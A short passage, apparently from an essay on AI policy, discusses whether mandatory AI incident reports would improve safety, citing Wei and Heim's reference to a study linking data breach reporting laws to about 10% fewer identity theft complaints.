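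Whether better reports would make AI safer is a separate question. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because companies took more care once they knew they would have to report. This supports requiring companies to report incidents, but it doesn't show which questions the form should include.
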